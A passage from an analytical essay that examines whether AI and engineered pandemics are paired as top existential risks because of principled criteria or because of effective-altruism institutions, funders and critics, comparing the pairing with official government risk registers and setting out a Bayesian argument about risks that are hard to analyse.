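If the four criteria do not cleanly select AI and engineered pandemics, the frequent pairing of the two still needs an explanation. Perhaps the criteria are roughly right, and people who apply them carefully arrive at about the same pair. Or perhaps effective altruists chose both causes early on, and the pairing spread through the institutions they built and funded.

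These explanations predict different things. If the criteria explain the pairing, people with no connection to effective altruism should also single out AI and engineered pandemics, and technologies should be added to or dropped from the group as the evidence about them changes. If a community explains it, both causes should rely on the same people, donors and books, and organizations outside the community should rank the risks differently. Neither test is decisive, because a community could adopt the pair for good reasons and then promote it.

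### The Oxford network

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and the university closed it in April 2024. In between, people who worked there produced much of the case for both risks, including the vulnerable world hypothesis, Ord's *The Precipice*, the 2008 survey, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates for biology, and Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of attack and defence.

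Ord also helped to start effective altruism. In 2009 he, the philosopher William MacAskill and others launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charity. Two years later MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do the most good. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd describes how the organisation began with global health, then recommended preventing the next pandemic long before Covid and working on AI risk long before ChatGPT.

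80,000 Hours says in *Our list of the most pressing world problems* that AI and catastrophic pandemics have been its top issues since 2016. It says it draws mainly on advice from people who work on effective altruism, AI and existential risk, and gives Coefficient Giving as an example. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, has long been 80,000 Hours' largest funder. 80,000 Hours also offers a free copy of Ord's *The Precipice* to anyone who joins its newsletter. A newcomer might therefore meet the pairing in Ord's book, on the 80,000 Hours website and in Coefficient Giving's strategy without realising how closely the three are connected.

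### Who pays for the work

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Snyder-Beattie moved there from the Future of Humanity Institute to work on biosecurity. One person has overseen both the AI and biosecurity work for the past 18 months. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives the latest figures for both causes.

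| Year | AI safety | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Over $150 million so far |

Both budgets slightly more than doubled in 2025, but AI received about five and a half times as much as biosecurity over 2024 and 2025 together. According to Cremer and Kemp, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for AI risks and $99 million for biosecurity by December 2021, a ratio of only about two to one.

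Coefficient Giving provides most private funding for AI safety. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists 11 donors who gave roughly $550 million in 2025, and attributes about $400 million of that, or a little over 70 per cent, to Coefficient. Using Coefficient's own, lower figure would give about the same share. These figures are best guesses, include some double counting, and exclude spending by governments and AI companies. Coefficient's share may fall to just over half in 2026 as other donors expand. One new donor is the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI, whose "AI resilience" programme also covers biosecurity.

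Biosecurity, by contrast, gets most of its money from outside effective altruism. A rough estimate made under contract to Open Philanthropy put the world's spending on preventing and limiting outbreaks at about $130 billion a year, most of it from governments. Foundations supplied about $1 billion, and effective altruist donors gave only about 4 per cent of that $1 billion. The largest private funders were the Wellcome Trust and the Gates Foundation. In February 2026 the Pandemic Fund (2026), which helps poorer countries prepare for outbreaks, allocated $499.6 million in a single round, about twice what Coefficient Giving has committed to biosecurity since the start of 2024.

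But by the same estimate, hardly any philanthropists outside effective altruism funded better protective equipment, germicidal light or research into the worst pandemics. So the effective altruism community funds most private work on AI safety and extreme pandemics, but not most work on infectious disease.

This pattern fits the community explanation, but it would also appear if the community had noticed dangers that others neglected. 80,000 Hours deliberately ranks problems by how little attention they get, as well as by their size and how solvable they are, so its list is a guide to where an extra person could help most, not a ranking of the greatest dangers. The organisation estimates that preventing engineered pandemics receives $1–2 billion a year, about 1/500th of what climate change receives, so climate change could come lower on the list even if it were the larger danger.

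The donors also care about other causes. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* reports that Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 support for GiveWell's recommended charities to $1 billion, about as much as it expects to spend on AI. Those charities mostly work on health in poor countries.

AI and engineered pandemics are also becoming less distinct as a pair within the community. By January 2026, the version of the list in Small Wars Journal's *80,000 Hours’ List of The Most Pressing World Problems* (2026) put AI systems that seek power first, extreme concentration of power second and engineered pandemics third. The second is mostly about people using AI to seize control. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) explains that more issues had become apparent as AI advanced. Biosecurity work is also increasingly justified by risks from AI.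 Coefficient Giving's April 2026 call for proposals, *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity*, began with the ways AI might help people make new biological weapons.

### Cremer and Kemp's critique

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp wrote *Democratising Risk* while working in the field, Cremer at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They argue that most influential work on existential risk follows a "techno-utopian approach" with three parts. The first is transhumanism, the view that enhanced or digital successors to humanity could live far better lives than people do now. The second is total utilitarianism, the view that we should create as much well-being as possible, including by adding happy people. The third is strong longtermism, the view that the distant future deserves overwhelming weight.

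Few people hold all three views. Cremer and Kemp note that in one survey, less than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. The field was also concentrated in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and depended heavily on very rich donors. Yet it had already influenced a report by the UN Secretary-General and advice to the British government. Cremer and Kemp think it is dangerous for such a small and unusual group to decide which risks the rest of humanity should take.

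Their criticism of the field's methods is more directly relevant to the pairing of engineered pandemics with AI. Researchers usually start with a short list of hazards and ask whether each one could kill everybody. Disaster specialists also ask how exposed people are to a hazard, how vulnerable they are, and whether their response might make matters worse. A drought, for example, may cause a famine in one country and only higher food prices in another. Cremer and Kemp warn that researchers who look for a single hazard that could kill everyone "will end up writing science fiction". Speculative dangers such as AI rank highest because nobody can rule them out, while climate change ranks lower because scientists know enough about it to doubt that it would cause extinction directly.

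In a footnote, they add that people in the field were often willing to stop dangerous biological research but hardly ever proposed stopping AI. They suspect this is because AI, unlike gain-of-function research, is central to the techno-utopian future. If so, the community was judging its two exceptional risks by different standards. This criticism was fair in 2021 but is weaker now. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the field's main donors, now supports speed limits and off-switches for AI, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, and Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop the development of superintelligence altogether.

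One reply to the critique is that communities with different values can reasonably specialise in different problems. Utilitarians may be overrepresented among people who study extinction, but they are a small minority in most other fields. This is a good defence of studying unusual risks, but it is less convincing once the research leads to surveillance or bans that would affect everyone.

The critique also leaves open whether the ranking depends on the community's unusual values. 80,000 Hours says that someone who cared only about people alive today would plausibly still put AI and biological risks first if they expected transformative AI as soon as 2030. Without that expectation and the community's other distinctive views, global health might rank first. On this account, the pairing depends at least as much on a forecast about AI as on longtermism.

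### Torres and Gebru's critique

The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru make a more hostile argument. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Broadly, these movements look forward to enhanced humans, settlement of space or superhuman machines, or try to reason carefully about how to do good. The term dates from a series on eugenics that Torres edited for the news site Truthdig, according to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*

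DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, introduces her 2024 paper with Torres on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Torres and Gebru argue that the values behind the race to build artificial general intelligence descend from twentieth-century eugenics, which also promised to perfect humanity. They think those who promise utopia from AI and those who fear extinction from it belong to the same tradition. Torres also objects that longtermists consider the loss of trillions of possible future people worse than the deaths of everyone alive, and might use this belief to justify harming people now.

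Brennan replies in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism. Brennan accepts that many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions that outsiders would find strange, but argues that sharing assumptions is not the same as sharing an ideology. Republicans and Democrats, for example, both believe in elections but agree about little else. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it causes deaths. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

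Brennan thinks the real dispute is about facts. A person who expects AI to threaten human survival within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change, whatever their philosophy. Brennan is mostly right about AI, but goes too far in saying that philosophy hardly matters. A 1 per cent chance of extinction is alarming on almost any view, but how much people should give up to reduce it depends partly on whether they count future generations.

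The TESCREAL argument also explains only half of the pairing, since someone who hopes for digital minds has a special reason to think about AI but not about viruses. Moreover, Torres shares some of the community's concerns. Brennan quotes Torres as saying that, if advanced technologies keep developing at the current rate, a global catastrophe is almost certainly "a matter of when rather than if", and notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research. So a person can reject longtermism and still fear these technologies, although Torres is not a fully independent witness because Torres was once a longtermist.

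### Warnings from outside effective altruism

Joy's essay on self-replicating technologies appeared in 2000, 11 years before effective altruism got its name. In *Our Final Century* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving to 2100 without a severe setback. He feared attacks and accidents with engineered viruses, and he also discussed superintelligent machines, nanotechnology and risky physics experiments.

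These books and essays show that people did not need effective altruism to worry about both technologies. But neither Joy nor Rees singled out these two, and Joy was not wholly independent of the traditions that Torres and Gebru criticise. He wrote his essay after a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, a leading transhumanist, and he relied on Drexler for his account of nanotechnology. Rees and Tallinn later co-founded the Cambridge centre where Kemp worked.

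Concern about biological weapons is much older. Governments agreed to ban their use in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, and to ban their development and possession in the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972. Three years later biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules for combining DNA from different organisms. The epidemiologist D. A. Henderson, who had led the campaign to eradicate smallpox, founded a centre for civilian biodefence at Johns Hopkins University in 1998. Open Philanthropy began making large grants to the centre almost two decades later.

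Experts feared engineered disease before effective altruists did, but most of these earlier experts were worried about wars, terrorist attacks and epidemics, and had no reason to compare pathogens with AI. The effective altruism community's distinctive contribution was to raise the threshold for the gravest risks from mass death to extinction or permanent collapse, and to rank biological risks beside AI on that scale.

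Some changes in the list of feared technologies also look like responses to evidence. Mirror life joined the list after scientists who had hoped to create it concluded that it would be too dangerous. Nanotechnology is a less clear case, because people lost interest in it without settling whether it was possible.

### What official lists contain

Official lists offer a better test, because the people who compile them have other employers and funders. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, founded in 1945 by scientists including some who had worked on the first atomic bombs, sets the Doomsday Clock each year. Its 2026 statement, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, names nuclear war, climate change, the misuse of biotechnology and the potential threat of AI, in that order. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 lists severe pandemics and threats from emerging technologies alongside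 nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and sudden changes in the climate.

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) covers the most serious risks to the country. It mainly ranks sudden emergencies, but it also has a section on "chronic" risks, which build up over years. BCI's *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025) describes a later edition, and the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains the current one. UKHSA, Britain's health security agency, published its own first ranking in June 2026.

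| List | Date | Pandemics | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US catastrophic risk law | 2022 | Listed, without a rank | Only as one of the "emerging technologies" |
| UK government | 2023 | Catastrophic, 5–25% likely | Chronic risk, outside the main ranking |
| BCI, on the UK register | 2025 | Most likely of the catastrophic risks | Not among the risks it highlights as catastrophic |
| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | January 2026 | Misuse of biotechnology, named third | Named fourth |
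| Small Wars Journal, on 80,000 Hours | January 2026 | Engineered pandemics, third | First and second |
| UKHSA | June 2026 | Respiratory infections with pandemic potential, first | Not a health hazard |
| UK government | 2026 | Catastrophic, 5–25% likely | Chronic risk, outside the main ranking |

This at first appears to support the view that the grouping reflects one community's priorities. The official bodies take both dangers seriously, but none of them puts AI and engineered pandemics in a category of their own. The 2026 British risk register ranks a pandemic and a failure of the water supply as joint worst, and it lists AI as a chronic risk alongside climate change and antibiotic resistance.

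"AI" and "pandemic" also mean different things on different lists. The British pandemic scenario covers any unknown pathogen that makes half the population ill, wherever it came from. On AI, the Bulletin writes mainly about military uses and disinformation, though it also warns that AI could help people design pathogens. The British guide mainly discusses cyberattacks. None of these is a misaligned system taking control. Listing AI and pandemics as serious dangers therefore does not by itself mean agreeing with Ord.

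But the British register could hardly have confirmed Ord's ranking even if he were right. It covers only the next five years, or two for deliberate attacks, and leaves out highly unlikely extremes. If Ord's 1 in 30 chance of an existential engineered pandemic were spread evenly over a century, it would come to about 0.17 per cent in five years. That is within the register's lowest band of likelihood, so a civil servant who accepted Ord's figure could still leave the scenario out. Official lists are much better evidence of what governments prepare for than of the worst things that could happen this century.

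The extinction statement of May 2023 comes closer to pairing the two risks. Hundreds of AI scientists and other public figures said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal ...". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Few of the scientists owed their careers to effective altruism, although Open Philanthropy had given money to the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement.

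The statement names AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and does not specify engineered pandemics. The last two seem to be examples of risks that governments already accept as priorities. Someone could sign the statement without believing that AI resembles a virus in any way.

### Worry about what is hard to analyse

Ben Garfinkel has suggested a third explanation, which requires neither special criteria nor a biased community. He noticed that people who study existential risk worry most about the dangers that are hardest to analyse. A reasonable person who has just heard about a new danger might give it a 10 per cent chance of leading to existential catastrophe by default. Garfinkel thinks that in about nine cases out of ten, people would become less worried if they could study the danger properly. The dangers that are hard to study would therefore stay near the top of the ranking as most of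 the others fell.

Suppose that ten dangers are each estimated at 10 per cent, and that analysing any one of them has a 90 per cent chance of lowering its estimate to 1 per cent. For the original 10 per cent to be consistent, the analysis must otherwise raise the estimate to 91 per cent, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 91 = 10. If researchers can analyse only nine of the dangers, they will probably lower about eight estimates to 1 per cent and raise one to 91 per cent. The tenth danger, which nobody has analysed, will stay at 10 per cent and outrank most of the others.

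Ord's estimates fit this pattern well. Asteroids, which astronomers can count and track, have one of the lowest estimates. The fossil record limits how high the risk from natural pandemics could plausibly be, and scientists have models of the climate. There is no comparable evidence about misaligned AI, and Ord calls the case for it the most speculative of any major risk in his book. Unforeseen risks, which nobody can analyse, tie for the second-highest estimate.

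The threat from engineered pandemics is obscure partly because biosecurity researchers avoid publishing detailed scenarios in case someone uses them. Thorstad complains that he has struggled to get effective altruists to tell him directly what the threat is supposed to be. There are good reasons for this secrecy, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes whose discovery might make everyone less worried.

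This way of ranking dangers can be rational. A person can expect AI to probably look less dangerous once it is better understood and still, until then, worry about it more than about a danger that is already well understood. A doctor may think an unexplained lump is probably harmless but still investigate it before a mole that has already tested benign. Bostrom makes a related point about very low estimates. Suppose an analysis puts a risk at one in a million but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be 10 per cent. The overall risk is then about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the original estimate.

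Garfinkel's argument does not supply a starting probability. People who learn nothing new will stay where they began, whether that was 10 per cent or 1 in 10,000. Garfinkel has the impression that some people who are very worried about AI start near 50 per cent and ask for evidence to lower the figure, while he starts low and needs arguments to raise it. Where evidence is scarce, a community can therefore greatly influence its members' estimates, because they may learn their starting point from each other.

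The explanation also has exceptions. Advanced nanotechnology is still hard to analyse, but few people worry about it now. Clearer evidence has not always been reassuring either. The laboratory trial with novices slightly lowered forecasts of an epidemic, but tests of what AI models know about virology and whether they can copy themselves have mostly increased concern.

### Where a belief came from and whether it is true

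None of this settles whether AI and engineered pandemics are exceptionally dangerous. People often come to true beliefs through friends, employers or a book someone gave them. Most people who worry about antibiotic resistance learned about it from doctors, who have a professional interest in the subject, and the worry is still justified. If a donor pays for research that finds a real danger, the danger is no smaller because the donor expected it. The same applies to critics. Torres's change of mind about longtermism does not make it false.

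A shared origin does matter when people treat agreement as evidence. Suppose a claim has a 1 per cent chance of being true, and an expert is twice as likely to endorse it if it is true as if it is false. One endorsement raises the probability to about 2 per cent. Ten independent endorsements multiply the odds by 2^10, or 1,024, and raise the probability to about 91 per cent. But if nine of the experts are only repeating the tenth, the probability stays at about 2 per cent.

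A researcher who first heard about engineered pandemics from Ord may have spent years checking his reasoning since, so their agreement with him is still some evidence. Agreement among experts is weaker evidence when they rely on each other's estimates, or when a funder mostly hires and supports people who already share its view. Both probably happen here. 80,000 Hours takes advice from the organisation that funds it, and many of the experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament had attended an effective altruism meeting.

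The most useful endorsements therefore come from people whose careers and starting assumptions do not depend on the community, such as veterans of arms control, public health officials and computer scientists who became worried late in their careers. Many of them agree that engineered pathogens or advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe, but far fewer have said that these two risks belong in a separate category from all others.
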